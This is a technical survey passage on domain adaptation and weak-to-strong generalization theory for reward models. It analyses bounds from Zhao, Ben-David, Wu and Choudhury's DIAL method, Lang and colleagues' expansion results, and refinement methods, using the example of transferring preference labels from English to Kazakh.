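Johansson and colleagues also showed that discarding information can never reduce the joint error. Any predictor that uses the features is also a predictor on the full inputs, so restricting the network to those features can only reduce the set of predictors it can choose from.

In practice the damage is usually partial. Zhao and colleagues used domain-adversarial training to transfer digit classifiers between three collections of images. In all four transfers they tried, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits their theory, although long training could also harm a network's features in other ways. A developer without target labels would not know when to stop training,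 because they could not see target accuracy start to fall.

*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) derives the conditions that features must meet for every predictor that is best on the source to also be best on the target. The features must take the same range of values in each domain, though the frequencies may differ, and a single predictor using them must be able to do as well as possible in both. The second condition again depends on the target labels. For images, Ruan and colleagues avoid needing those labels by using captions, which tend to describe a sketch and a photograph of the same object in similar words. Pairs of translated texts could perhaps serve the same purpose for languages, provided that the translations preserve whatever makes one response better than another.

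### When the frequencies of labels differ

Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which limits how good any predictor based on matched features can be. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Write d(Y) for this distance between the label frequencies in the two domains, and d(Z) for the distance between the features. If d(Y) is at least as large as d(Z), then

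ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ (d(Y) − d(Z))².

If the features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the predictions based on them. The predictions therefore can't match the true labels in both domains if the label frequencies differ.

An overseer that passes or fails single responses faces this problem. If 90% of source responses and 50% of target responses deserve to pass, d(Y) is about 0.38, and with perfectly matched features the two errors must add up to at least 7%. With only two labels, a direct count gives a much higher minimum. Because the features match, the overseer passes the same share of responses in both domains. Its error is at least the gap between that share and 90% in the source domain, and between that share and 50% in the target domain. The two errors therefore add up to at least 40%, so an overseer with no source errors gets at least 40% of target responses wrong.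 The same reasoning applies to absolute scores, such as grades from 1 to 5, if the true grades are distributed differently in the two domains.

The bound is uninformative for preference pairs. Developers usually present the two responses in random order, so the first is better half the time in every domain. Then d(Y) is 0, and the theorem guarantees only that the errors add up to at least 0. The target error can still be high. In the one-dimensional example, the labels are also balanced and the target error is 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is trivial in that case.

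The counting argument can still help with pairs if they are sorted by some attribute. Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of source pairs and 30% of target pairs. If the matched features still record which response is longer, the reward model picks the longer response equally often in both domains, and its error rates in the two domains must again add up to at least 40%. On Clymer and colleagues' length datasets, where the preference reverses completely, they would add up to at least 100%. To calculate this limit for its pharmacists, the company would have to know how often they prefer the longer response. It can't learn that from unlabelled pairs, but it could ask a few of the pharmacists.

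### Assumptions that make prediction possible

All the impossibility results concern the worst case. In the proofs, the target labels are chosen to defeat the algorithm, and nothing suggests that real labels are. Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation works in practice. In their example with odd and even numbers, most people would guess that adding one word doesn't turn an unacceptable response into an acceptable one. If that were true, a predictor built on that guess would make no errors. The theorems imply only that the guess has to come from somewhere other than the unlabelled data.

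Overlap between the domains is one such assumption. In *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David (2012) considers the case where every target input is at least C times as likely in the source as in the target. Under covariate shift, the target error is at most the source error divided by C. If C is one half, a source error of 5% limits the target error to 10%. If the target is in a language that the source doesn't contain, C is 0 and the bound provides no guarantee.

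Even when the domains overlap, learning a good predictor can be hard. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) assumes covariate shift, a C of at least one half, and a very simple model class known to contain a perfect target predictor. In the worst case, the number of examples needed still grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs. There are 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, which would require around 10⁴⁰ examples.

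Avoiding such numbers requires assuming that similar inputs usually have the same label. Ben-David describes a guarantee for the simplest method based on this idea, which gives each target input the label of its nearest source example. But the guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of features grows. With 20 features, halving the part of the bound that depends on sample size takes about two million times as many labelled examples. More recent theorems use expansion, a condition on how examples are connected to their neighbours, and depend less directly on the number of features.

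Other assumptions restrict how the domains may differ. Assuming label shift is enough to determine target accuracy if the inputs for each label are sufficiently distinct. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves that unlabelled inputs can also determine the distribution of target labels under a broader family of changes, if the family is specified in advance and every label occurs in the target.

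The choice among these assumptions depends partly on who can check them. Ben-David and colleagues argue that a good assumption should support a proof and also be one that an expert in the domain can judge. A pharmacist who reads English and Kazakh could look at 50 translated comparisons and say whether the better English response is still better in Kazakh. Nobody has a comparable intuition about whether the joint error is small for the thousands of internal features in a large reward model.

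## A bound for reward models and its experimental test

Most theorems in domain adaptation concern classifiers that label one input at a time. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) applies the theory to reward models. Its method, DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language), trains a reward model on labelled comparisons from a source domain and unlabelled text from a target domain. Wu and Choudhury prove a bound on the reward model's error in the target domain and test DIAL on four kinds of transfer. They also use it during reinforcement learning, with the policy's latest responses as the target. The method did well in most of the tests, but the theorem is false as stated, and correcting it brings back the need for target labels.

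### How DIAL trains a reward model

DIAL starts from a language model (Google's Gemma-2b in these experiments), which turns a prompt and a response into a list of 2,048 numbers called an embedding. Two smaller components take the embedding as input. The reward head computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers. The critic is a small neural network that estimates how far apart the two domains are.

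The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that source embeddings must move to match the target's. This distance also equals the largest possible gap between a function's average outputs in the source and the target, among all functions whose output changes by at most 1 when the embedding moves a distance of 1. This second definition is easier to train with.

Each round of training first updates the critic a few times, with the language model fixed, to widen the gap between the critic's average outputs in the two domains. A penalty keeps the critic's slope close to 1. The round then updates the language model, with the critic fixed, to narrow the gap, which makes source and target embeddings similar. The language model and the reward head also learn from the source comparisons through the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The critic receives responses one at a time,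 without labels or any indication of which two belong to the same comparison.

Shen, Qu and colleagues developed this recipe for classifiers in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017). Ordinary domain-adversarial training uses a domain classifier instead of a critic. If the domain classifier becomes perfect, as it easily can with two languages, it gives the network almost no signal about how to bring the domains together. Even then, the Wasserstein distance falls gradually as the domains get closer. On 12 transfers between types of Amazon reviews, the recipe raised average accuracy from 77.8% to 82.4%, while domain-adversarial training reached 80.7%.

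The critic's estimate is only approximate. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) explains that nobody can compute the distance exactly in practice, because that would require searching all functions with a limited slope and knowing each domain's full distribution, not just a sample. The approximation may still be good enough for training. *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* (Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin, 2019) compared methods for training generative models and found that the one that estimated the distance more accurately did not produce the best results. Forecasting target error is more demanding because the estimated distance itself must be accurate.

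### A theorem without a joint error

The theorem uses a smoothed version of the pairwise error. For each comparison, it takes the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the worse response, and it averages these probabilities over the domain:

ε(r) = average of σ(r(worse) − r(better)).

A comparison contributes 0.12 if the better response scores 2 points higher and 0.88 if it scores 2 points lower. Every misjudged pair contributes at least one half, so the share of misjudged pairs is at most twice ε.

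The theorem also assumes that the reward is K-Lipschitz, which means that moving a response by some distance changes its score by at most K times that distance. Wu and Choudhury then state that

ε_T(r) ≤ ε_S(r) + (K/2) W(S, T),

where W(S, T) is the Wasserstein distance between the responses in the two domains. Unlike the classical bound, this one has no joint error, so a developer could estimate everything on the right without target labels. That should arouse suspicion, because a limit on K restricts the reward model without restricting what people prefer.

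A small example shows that the theorem fails. Let each embedding be a single number z and let the reward be r(z) = 2z, so that K is 2. Each domain contains one kind of comparison:

| | Better response | Worse response | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | z = 1 | z = 0 | σ(0 − 2) = 0.12 |
| Target | z = 0.1 | z = 1.1 | σ(2.2 − 0.2) = 0.88 |

Half of the source responses are at 0 and half are at 1. Adding 0.1 to each gives the target responses, so the distance between source and target is 0.1. The theorem therefore bounds the target error by 0.12 + (2/2) × 0.1 = 0.22, but the true error is 0.88. This can happen even if both domains share the same standards, because a single true reward could rank 1 above 0 and 0.1 above 1.1, and the theorem doesn't limit how quickly the true reward may change.

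### Where the proof loses the order

The first part of the proof is sound. The function σ changes at most a quarter as fast as its input, and the difference between two scores changes by at most K times the total distance that the two responses move. The error on a comparison therefore changes by at most K/2 times the average distance that its two responses move, provided that the same response is still better after the move.

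Wu and Choudhury then rewrite the average over comparisons as an average over single responses. They assign each response y the average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over its possible partners y′ and apply the Wasserstein distance to the distribution of y. In the original error, y was always the worse response of the pair, while in the rewritten version it can be either. But if every pair is counted twice, once with each response as y, the average is exactly 0.5 for every reward model in every domain, because σ(a) + σ(−a) = 1.

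The proof would still fail with the worse response kept as y, because the better response can also change between domains. Suppose the worse response is at 0 in both domains, while the better one is at 1 in the source and at −1 in the target. The distribution of y is then the same in both domains, so its Wasserstein distance is 0, but the error rises from 0.12 to 0.88.

Measuring the distance between ordered pairs repairs the bound, because better responses must then move to better ones and worse responses to worse ones. In the first example, the better response moves 0.9, from 1 to 0.1, and the worse one moves 1.1, from 0 to 1.1. The average is 1.0, so the bound becomes 0.12 + 1.0 = 1.12, which is correct but vacuous. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026), which concerns the search for better designs using only records of past ones, also measures the Wasserstein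 distance between pairs rather than single items. For a reward model, however, ordering the target pairs requires knowing which response in each is better, and a company that knew this could count the reward model's mistakes directly.

One could instead guess the order from the reward model's own predictions. *DeepJDOT* (2018) does something similar for classifiers. It matches features and labels together and fills in the unknown target labels with the classifier's predictions. But if the reward model is wrong about the target, the order it predicts will be wrong too. In the example, it would predict that the response at 1.1 is better, so the ordered pairs would appear to be only 0.1 apart and the calculation would again give 0.22.

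Another way to repair the theorem is to put the joint error back. Shen and colleagues kept it in their bound for classifiers, even though they assumed that both domains share the same correct labels. *Learning List-Level Domain-Invariant Representations for Ranking* (Xian, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) also keeps it in a bound for ranking lists of items such as search results. A comparison is a list of two items. The paper's distance between lists ignores which item is better, so it can be measured without labels, but the joint error requires them. In the example, a reward with K = 2 can give the responses at 0 and 0.1 scores that differ by at most 0.2, and the same limit applies to those at 1 and 1.1. The source and target errors of any such reward therefore add up to at least 0.90, and a bound containing that term rules nothing out.

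Xian and colleagues also found a practical reason to match whole lists rather than single items. The items can match across domains while the lists remain quite different. If the source lists are (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) and the target lists are (1, 3, 5) and (2, 4, 6), the items match perfectly but no list appears in both domains. Xian and colleagues trained a model to rank web passages and adapted it to news and to two biomedical collections. On one of the biomedical collections, matching single items lowered a standard ranking score from 0.554 to 0.534, while matching whole lists raised it to 0.571. Matching whole lists also did best on the other two collections, although on a fourth it did slightly worse than no adaptation. DIAL matches single responses, so it might improve if its critic compared whole pairs. That comparison still wouldn't show which response in a target pair is better.

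Even a correct bound would be informative only if the distance between the domains were small compared with the distance between good and bad responses. To reach a source error of 0.12, a reward model has to score better responses about 2 points higher than worse ones. If better and worse responses are a distance s apart, K must be at least 2/s, so the bound adds at least W/s to the source error, where W is the distance between the domains. The share of misjudged pairs can be twice the smoothed error, so ruling out chance performance requires a smoothed error below 0.25. With a source error of 0.12, the domains must therefore be less than about 0.13s apart.

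A small Wasserstein distance is also weak evidence by itself. Halving all the embeddings halves the distance, but the reward head's weights must then double to produce the same scores, so K doubles and the bound stays the same. DIAL reduces the distance during training without limiting K. Wu and Choudhury do not calculate the bound for any of their trained models, so their experiments test the training method but not how closely the bound tracks error.

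### Four kinds of transfer

In each experiment, Wu and Choudhury compared DIAL with a reward model trained only on the source comparisons. They also trained reward models on target labels, which DIAL never receives, to see how much room for improvement there was. The table shows their results averaged over the languages, forums or sets of examples in each experiment. The last row gives a rank correlation, which measures how well the reward model's ordering of essays matches the human scores. A perfect match has a correlation of 1.

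| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels only | Both sets of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| Formal English to original posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| Ten examples to a full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Short arguments to long essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The language experiment used questions and pairs of answers from three Reddit forums, on legal advice, science and simple explanations. Each forum supplied 13,000 to 20,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for testing, and Wu and Choudhury translated them by machine. DIAL improved accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of forum and language. The largest gain was on legal advice in Korean, from 60% to 68%. The exception was simple explanations in Chinese, where the model trained on English was already as good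 as one trained on Chinese labels. On average, DIAL matched other models that used target labels, although it used none.

Exposure to the target language doesn't seem to explain the gain. Wu and Choudhury trained another reward model on the English comparisons and also trained it to predict the next word in the target text. It averaged 62%, no better than the model trained on English alone.

The set-up was favourable in that the English and translated collections contained the same questions and answers, and so had the same topics and the same mixture of good and bad responses. Each translated comparison also kept its English label, so the experiment included no changes in what people implicitly prefer. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), which considers the same problem of labelled source preferences and an unlabelled target,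 lists such changes among the shifts to expect.

In the second experiment, the source posts were again rewritten versions of the target posts. A larger Gemma model rewrote the Reddit posts in formal, grammatical English to make the source, and the originals, with their slang and spelling mistakes, were the target. DIAL closed a little over half of the gap to the models trained on target labels. It came closest to them on legal advice, with 76% against 77%, and was furthest behind on simple explanations, with 70% against 74%.

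The third experiment used ten labelled comparisons from a safety dataset as the source and the rest of that dataset as the target, with 130,000 unlabelled examples for training. Wu and Choudhury ran it with three different sets of ten. Accuracy rose from 86% to 97% with one set and from 85% to 94% with another. With the remaining set it rose from 82% to 85%, but the standard error was 4 points, so that gain may be noise. The ten examples and the full dataset come from the same distribution, so the true distance between the domains is zero. DIAL's unlabelled data made up for a tiny sample here, which is useful where experts are expensive, but the experiment is little evidence of how DIAL handles a change of domain.

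The essay experiment is closest to the problem of overseeing work that is hard to judge. The source was 20,000 fragments of student essays, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, with human scores that Wu and Choudhury turned into comparisons. The target was full essays. DIAL raised the rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.56, but a model trained on essay labels reached 0.86, so DIAL closed only about 14% of the gap. A baseline that used no full essays, but also learned to reproduce the preferred fragments, reached 0.56 as well. On linear correlation, DIAL scored 0.58 and this baseline 0.57, a difference well within the error of the experiment. The unlabelled essays therefore seem to have added almost nothing beyond what better use of the source data could provide.

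Wu and Choudhury suggest that essays differ too much from fragments for the embeddings to be aligned easily. That is plausible, and a good essay may also need qualities, such as organisation, that no fragment can display. A model trained on both sets of labels judged essays as well as one trained on essay labels alone. But a network can easily recognise fragments by their length and apply a separate standard to them, so this result doesn't show that the standards for essays and fragments agree.

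DIAL closed the whole gap for English and Korean but about a seventh of it for fragments and essays. The classical divergence between the raw texts would not have predicted this difference. The fragments run from about 10 to 100 words and the essays from about 200 to 600, so a domain classifier could separate them by length alone. Their divergence would be 2, the same as for English and Korean.

### How to divide a data budget

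Wu and Choudhury's reasoning did lead to one successful prediction. They asked how to divide a fixed amount of data between N_S labelled source examples and N_T unlabelled target examples. They reasoned that the uncertainty in the source error shrinks like 1/√N_S, and the uncertainty in the estimated distance like 1/√N_S + 1/√N_T. If so, too little of either kind of data should reduce accuracy, and some mixture should be best. On Korean legal advice, accuracy peaked at about 60% source and 40% target.

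The location of the peak also fits if all three terms have the same constant and shrink at the rates Wu and Choudhury assumed, because their sum is then smallest when 61% of the data come from the source. But nothing in the theorem makes the constants equal, and the distance term almost certainly shrinks more slowly than they assumed. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that the Wasserstein distance between a sample of n examples and its distribution shrinks like n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the distance takes 1,024 times as many examples, and DIAL's embeddings have 2,048 dimensions. According to *Statistical optimal transport* (2024), this rate cannot be improved in general. The distance estimated by a critic with few parameters may converge faster, but such a critic can also miss real differences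 between the domains.

With the slower rate, uncertainty about the distance dominates and the best mixture moves towards an even split, which is not far from 60 to 40. Almost any theory in which both kinds of data help would predict a peak between the extremes. The experiment supports the advice to collect both kinds, but it is weak evidence for the formula.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

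Wu and Choudhury built an artificial task to test whether unlabelled data can correct a misleading rule. Each example lists five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the reward model must pick the odd one out. If the main category in the source domain is always fruit, a reward model can get every answer right by picking whatever is not fruit. That rule fails when the main category changes to snacks.

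Across all 20 pairings of five categories, training on the source alone gave an average accuracy of 32%, compared with 20% for random guessing. DIAL raised the average to 56% and improved accuracy in every pairing. From fruit to snacks, accuracy rose from 9%, worse than guessing, to 46%. Even with DIAL, the model got nearly half of the answers wrong on a task that is trivial for a person.

The uneven frequencies in this task may have helped DIAL. Four of the five possible answers always belong to the main category, so the easiest way to align the domains is to match the larger group in the source with the larger group in the target. But in ordinary comparisons, half of the responses are the better ones, so matching good responses with bad ones fits the frequencies just as well as matching good with good. In the counterexample to the theorem, that wrong matching is also the shortest.

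On Korean legal advice, DIAL correctly matched good Korean responses with good English ones. When Wu and Choudhury plotted the embeddings and coloured them by the hidden labels, the good responses in both languages lay near each other. Training on English alone left good and bad Korean responses mixed together. DIAL probably succeeded because the language model already represented a text and its translation similarly, so the critic only had to bring them closer. The representations would start further apart for a language the model barely knows.

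Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that DIAL could settle on the wrong matching between source and target. In their example, the source task is to find the vegetable among fruits, and the target task is to find the fruit among vegetables. The language model could align the embeddings of fruits and vegetables while the reward head learned to avoid fruit, a rule that is always right in the source and always wrong in the target. The same reversal occurs in the one-dimensional example by Zhao and colleagues. Wu and Choudhury propose using more varied target data, so that a rule about particular categories no longer works. For a complete reversal, a handful of target labels is an easier safeguard. If a reward model is either right on 90% of target pairs or wrong on 90% of them, ten labelled pairs are almost always enough to tell which.

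## Conditions under which labels carry over to unlabelled cases

Some theorists study links between individual cases, such as a sentence and its paraphrase or an English comparison and its translation, rather than the distance between whole domains. If a predictor usually gives linked cases the same answer, and enough links connect the labelled cases to the unlabelled ones, then its error rate on the labelled cases limits how high its error rate on the unlabelled cases can be.

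*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) develops this idea for students that learn from a weak teacher, which may be a smaller model or a crude rule. The teacher labels some cases (the "covered" ones), sometimes wrongly, and abstains on the rest (the "uncovered" ones).

Lang and colleagues use a rule for film reviews as their running example. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs in it more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse holds, and otherwise abstains. It covers only 6% of IMDb reviews. A student model given only word counts learned to copy the rule and was right on 50% of all reviews, no better than guessing. A linear classifier trained on the same labels, but using sentence embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together, reached 82%. A classifier trained on true labels reached 89%.

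### Neighbours, expansion and robustness

The theory works with any choice of neighbours, as long as the relation is mutual. Each film review's neighbours are the texts a paraphrasing model could produce from it.

Expansion measures how widely the neighbours of one group spread through another. A group B expands to a group A at rate c if, for every subset U of B above some minimum size q,

share of A that neighbours U > c × (U's share of B).

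With c = 0.8, the neighbours of any half of B make up more than 40% of A. The theorems require this only for subsets that a student in the model class could get entirely right or entirely wrong. They also count cases as neighbours only if they have the same true label, which excludes a paraphrase that turns a good review into a bad one.

The student must also be robust, meaning that it gives a case and its neighbours the same label. Earlier theorems required this to hold for all the neighbours of nearly every case, which ordinary networks don't achieve. Lang and colleagues allow the student to label a small share of each case's neighbours differently from the case itself. If it gives different labels to 2% of neighbouring pairs on average, at most 20% of cases can differ from more than a tenth of their neighbours. This looser condition requires that the expansion not depend on a few rare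 links.

### Correcting the teacher's mistakes

Let α be the teacher's error rate on covered cases with a given true label, and D the share of those cases on which the student disagrees with the teacher. Let b be the share of the teacher's mistakes that the student gets right. With two possible labels,

student's error = D + α − 2αb.

A student that copies every mistake has b = 0 and an error of D + α. Correcting a mistake removes an error and also accounts for some of the disagreement, so b is subtracted twice from D + α.

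Expansion puts a floor under b. If a robust student is right on most of the correctly labelled cases, it must also be right on their neighbours, which include many of the cases that the teacher got wrong. For covered negative reviews, Lang and colleagues measured α = 0.11, D = 0.12 and c = 0.85. Those values force b to be at least 0.82, so the student's error is at most

0.12 + 0.11 − 2 × 0.11 × 0.82 = 0.05,

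less than half the teacher's. They also give a simpler and looser bound, in which ν is the share of cases where the student is not robust:

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2αν / (1 − 2α).

Without the last term, this gives 9% for the same reviews. Both bounds assume that the student fits the teacher's labels reasonably well. But it must not fit them perfectly, or it would copy every mistake. The theory describes students that cannot learn the teacher's mistakes without also getting neighbouring cases wrong.

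### Reaching the cases the teacher left out

Suppose the student misjudges a share m of the uncovered cases. Those cases have correctly labelled neighbours among the covered ones, and a robust student makes the same mistake there, which shows up as disagreement with the teacher. The uncovered cases it gets right have some wrongly labelled neighbours, and there the student disagrees with the teacher because it is right. Adding the two kinds of disagreement gives

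D ≥ c(1 − α)m + cα(1 − m).

Solving for m and allowing for non-robust cases gives the bound:

uncovered error ≤ (D − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)) + ν(1 − α) / (1 − 2α).

The first term can't fall below q, the size under which subsets need not expand.

The company with Kazakh pharmacists could treat its English comparisons as covered, its Kazakh ones as uncovered, and a comparison and its translation as neighbours. Suppose its annotators are wrong on 10% of the English comparisons and the reward model disagrees with them on 12%. If the reward model is fully robust, the upper bound on its error in Kazakh is 6% when c is 0.8, 18% when c is 0.5 and 48% when c is 0.25. If the reward model is not robust on 5% of the Kazakh comparisons, the upper bound rises by about 6 percentage points.

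The classical bound is vacuous for these two languages because it allows for a network that reverses its choices in Kazakh. Robustness rules out that network, because its choice would change between the two versions of every translated pair. The company could check robustness without labels by scoring both versions of some comparisons and counting reversals.

Importance weighting cannot help here because, by definition, the covered and uncovered cases do not overlap. A paraphrase or translation link connects a covered case to a different, uncovered one. Some older bounds for weak teachers also fail when coverage is low. One that Lang and colleagues examined counts every uncovered case as an error, so its upper bound on error for the film reviews would be at least 94%.

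### Measuring expansion on film reviews

To measure c, Lang and colleagues generated a neighbour for each covered review. In one example, a negative review calls watching a film "an incredible burden", which the rule labels as positive. A paraphrasing model removes "incredible", so the rule no longer covers the review. GPT-4 then adds "horrible", and the rule labels the resulting review correctly. A classifier trained on true labels rejected paraphrases that changed the sentiment.

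They trained five students on different random subsets of the covered reviews and recorded the lowest expansion they found. This estimate can be too high or too low, because the five students may not include the worst one in the model class, which is intractable to find, and a single paraphrase per review misses other neighbours.

| Reviews | Teacher's error | Measured expansion | Ceiling on student's error | Student's error, worst of five |
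|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Covered, positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |
| Uncovered, negative | – | 0.16 and 0.98 | 37% | 16% |
| Uncovered, positive | – | 0.75 and 0.55 | 33% | 29% |

The uncovered rows have two rates because Lang and colleagues measured expansion to correctly labelled reviews separately from expansion to wrongly labelled ones, and used a version of the bound that allows the two rates to differ.

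All four ceilings are below 50%, which is rare for bounds of this kind. The ceiling for covered negative reviews correctly implies that the student improves on its teacher. The ceiling for covered positive reviews is above the teacher's error, and Lang and colleagues count the lack of improvement in the worst run as a success for the theory. But a ceiling that high is also compatible with improvement, and averaged over the five runs the student was slightly better than the teacher, at 69% against 67%. The ceilings also rank the groups imperfectly. Uncovered negative reviews share the highest ceiling, although the student did much better on them than on either group of positive reviews.

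These ceilings leave out the term for non-robust cases, which could matter a great deal. With the measured values for uncovered negative reviews, the theorem applies only if the student is non-robust on at most about 2% of them. The links to wrongly labelled reviews also matter. Lang and colleagues prove a weaker bound that doesn't use these links, but it gives ceilings of 58% and 84% for the uncovered reviews, which are worse than guessing.

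### Transfer between distant representations

*Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proves that a linear classifier can carry over to a domain whose representations lie far from those it was trained on, if the classes are arranged in the same way in both domains. It may therefore be unnecessary to move English and Korean embeddings close together, as Wu and Choudhury try to do with their method, DIAL.

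Their theorem concerns contrastive learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled pairs of related cases to place related cases close together and random cases apart. For an overseer that judges single responses, the four clusters would be good English, bad English, good Kazakh and bad Kazakh responses. Most links between related responses stay within a cluster. The theorem requires every Kazakh response to have several times as many links to English responses of the same quality as to those of the opposite quality. A good Kazakh response may still have more links to bad Kazakh responses than to good English ones.

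The links between domains can be sparse. Suppose that at most 5% of any response's links leave its cluster. With the example constant from HaoChen and colleagues, at least 2% of a Kazakh response's links must then go to English responses of the same quality, and at most an eighth as many to ones of the opposite quality. The proof uses a random walk along the links. A walk that starts at a good Kazakh response and reaches English is more likely to arrive at a good response than a bad one, and the learned representation preserves enough of this difference for a linear classifier to use.

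HaoChen and colleagues tested the idea on two image datasets in which the source and target contain different subtypes of the same classes. Their classifier, which compares an image with the average of each source class, was 72% and 65% accurate in the target, against 55% and 46% for logistic regression on the same representations. A simpler version was 67% and 62% accurate in the target but less accurate than logistic regression in the source, so anyone choosing between those two by source accuracy would have picked the worse one for the target.

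A large distance between English and Kazakh embeddings is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will fail. But the theorem gives no usable error estimate, because its bound contains unspecified constants. The theorem's main condition also refers to responses "of the same quality", which a developer can't recognise in Kazakh without labels.

### Weak labels that select an existing ability

A capable language model may already have learned what a pharmacist values in an answer, but not that it should apply that standard to a given task. Labels from a poor judge could then be enough to indicate that it should. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, treat the strong model as a mixture of hidden concepts, such as personas or ways of answering. The target is one of those concepts, which the weak teacher uses but carries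 out badly.

In this model, fine-tuning on the teacher's labels pulls the student towards the teacher, while its previous training keeps it near the original mixture. Both are biased, and no weighting of the two removes the error. If they pull equally, the remaining error is a quarter of each squared bias plus a term for their overlap. This can still be less than the teacher's own error, which is consistent with the gains that Burns and colleagues found, but the student falls short of the ceiling even with unlimited weak labels.

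Somerstep and colleagues propose refining the teacher's labels before training on them. They put several of the teacher's answers into the strong model's prompt, have it answer a new question in the same manner, and fine-tune it on the answers it produces. In theory, the chance that the strong model infers the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. It falls more slowly when the teacher is less accurate, and halving the teacher's alignment with the target quadruples the number of examples needed.

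One experiment taught models to talk like a pirate. A small model, Falcon 7B, got the accent right but named John Wayne as the star of a Paul Newman film. After seeing such answers, GPT-3.5 kept the accent and named the right actor. Another experiment compared methods on a test of truthfulness, with Llama 2 7B as the teacher and GPT-4o-mini as the student. Refinement scored 7.3 out of 10 for content and 8.0 for style, while training through an intermediate model scored 3.8 for content and 8.4 for style. On mathematics, training GPT-3.5 directly on weak solutions often made it worse, while training it on refined solutions improved it. PGR would not show such a loss, because it compares the student with its teacher and not with the strong model before training.

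The follow-up, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), proves that refinement also generally leaves an error. If the strong model infers a consumer's standard instead of a pharmacist's for 10% of prompts, about 10% of the refined labels follow the wrong standard, and refining more questions in the same way doesn't change that share. The paper also describes an idealised method that does reach the target. The method identifies the separate concepts in the strong model's outputs and in the weak data, matches them, and combines the strong model's version of each concept with the proportions found in the weak data. In a small persona experiment, it transferred the style without reducing accuracy, but Somerstep and colleagues say it may be impractical for real tasks.

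All of this assumes that the teacher's mistakes don't resemble another concept. In the 2024 paper, the teacher's answers have no systematic overlap with any concept except the right one. In the 2025 paper, each concept in the weak data must be closer to its true counterpart than to any other. Human overseers could easily break this assumption. If annotators without medical training prefer reassuring answers, their labels will fit a standard that the strong model also knows, and more examples will make the model more confident in that wrong standard. Random mistakes are much less harmful, because even noisy judgements of completeness provide evidence about which standard applies, which no amount of unlabelled data can do.

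### What pretraining contributes

Two theories from 2026 replace the assumption that the strong model "already knows" the task with something more specific. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues study the task of finding one direction in a high-dimensional space. A random starting direction has almost no correlation with the right one, about 0.001 in a million dimensions. They show that, for tasks without a simple linear or quadratic signal, a student starting from a random direction learns essentially nothing from a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, even if all the labels are correct.

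Pretraining can place the student close enough to the right direction for training to pull it closer. Weak labels distort that pull. If μ measures the pull's strength and φ the largest distortion, the theorem guarantees progress only until the student is about φ/μ from the right direction. Performance therefore improves at first and then levels off. The starting region for which Yao and colleagues can prove this extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the right direction in their examples, although it extended to about 50 degrees in simulations. They also tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo language models, and found that weak-to-strong gains appear fairly abruptly as pretraining proceeds.

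Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study reward models directly. In their setup, the true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single feature. Pretraining has narrowed the search for that feature to a small subspace, and the weak teacher's labels identify it within the subspace. With 10,000 input dimensions and a 100-dimensional subspace, the student needs on the order of 1,000 weak labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Training the teacher on true labels could take around 10 billion examples for a moderately hard feature. The student also keeps what it had learned about other tasks, provided enough of its neurons are devoted to them.

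This explains how a little supervision can have a large effect, but it doesn't show a student surpassing its teacher on the task itself. The teacher must already be closely aligned with the right feature, and the student is guaranteed only to match the teacher's error. Awano and Suzuki's experiments use synthetic data, and both theories assume Gaussian inputs. A developer can't calculate either bound for a real reward model, though the checkpoint results suggest testing how clearly a model represents a concept before relying on weak labels for it.

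### Which assumptions a developer can check

Of the theories here, the expansion bound comes closest to giving a numerical forecast. The company can measure two of the bound's inputs without true labels: how often the reward model's judgments differ from its annotators' in English, and how often those judgments change when the text is translated or paraphrased.

Estimating either the teacher's error rate or the expansion between correctly and wrongly labelled cases requires better labels for some English comparisons, because someone has to identify the teacher's mistakes. If experts recheck 400 comparisons and find 40 mistakes, an estimated expansion of 0.85 for a single set has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and the theorem depends on the expansion of the worst set.

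The difficulty is greater for uncovered cases. The relevant subset U is the set of the student's mistakes in Kazakh, and calculating expansion requires dividing by U's share of the Kazakh cases, which is the error rate the company wanted to predict. Lang and colleagues could calculate the equivalent share for the film reviews because all of them have true labels. They present the measurement as evidence for their assumptions rather than as a tool for developers.

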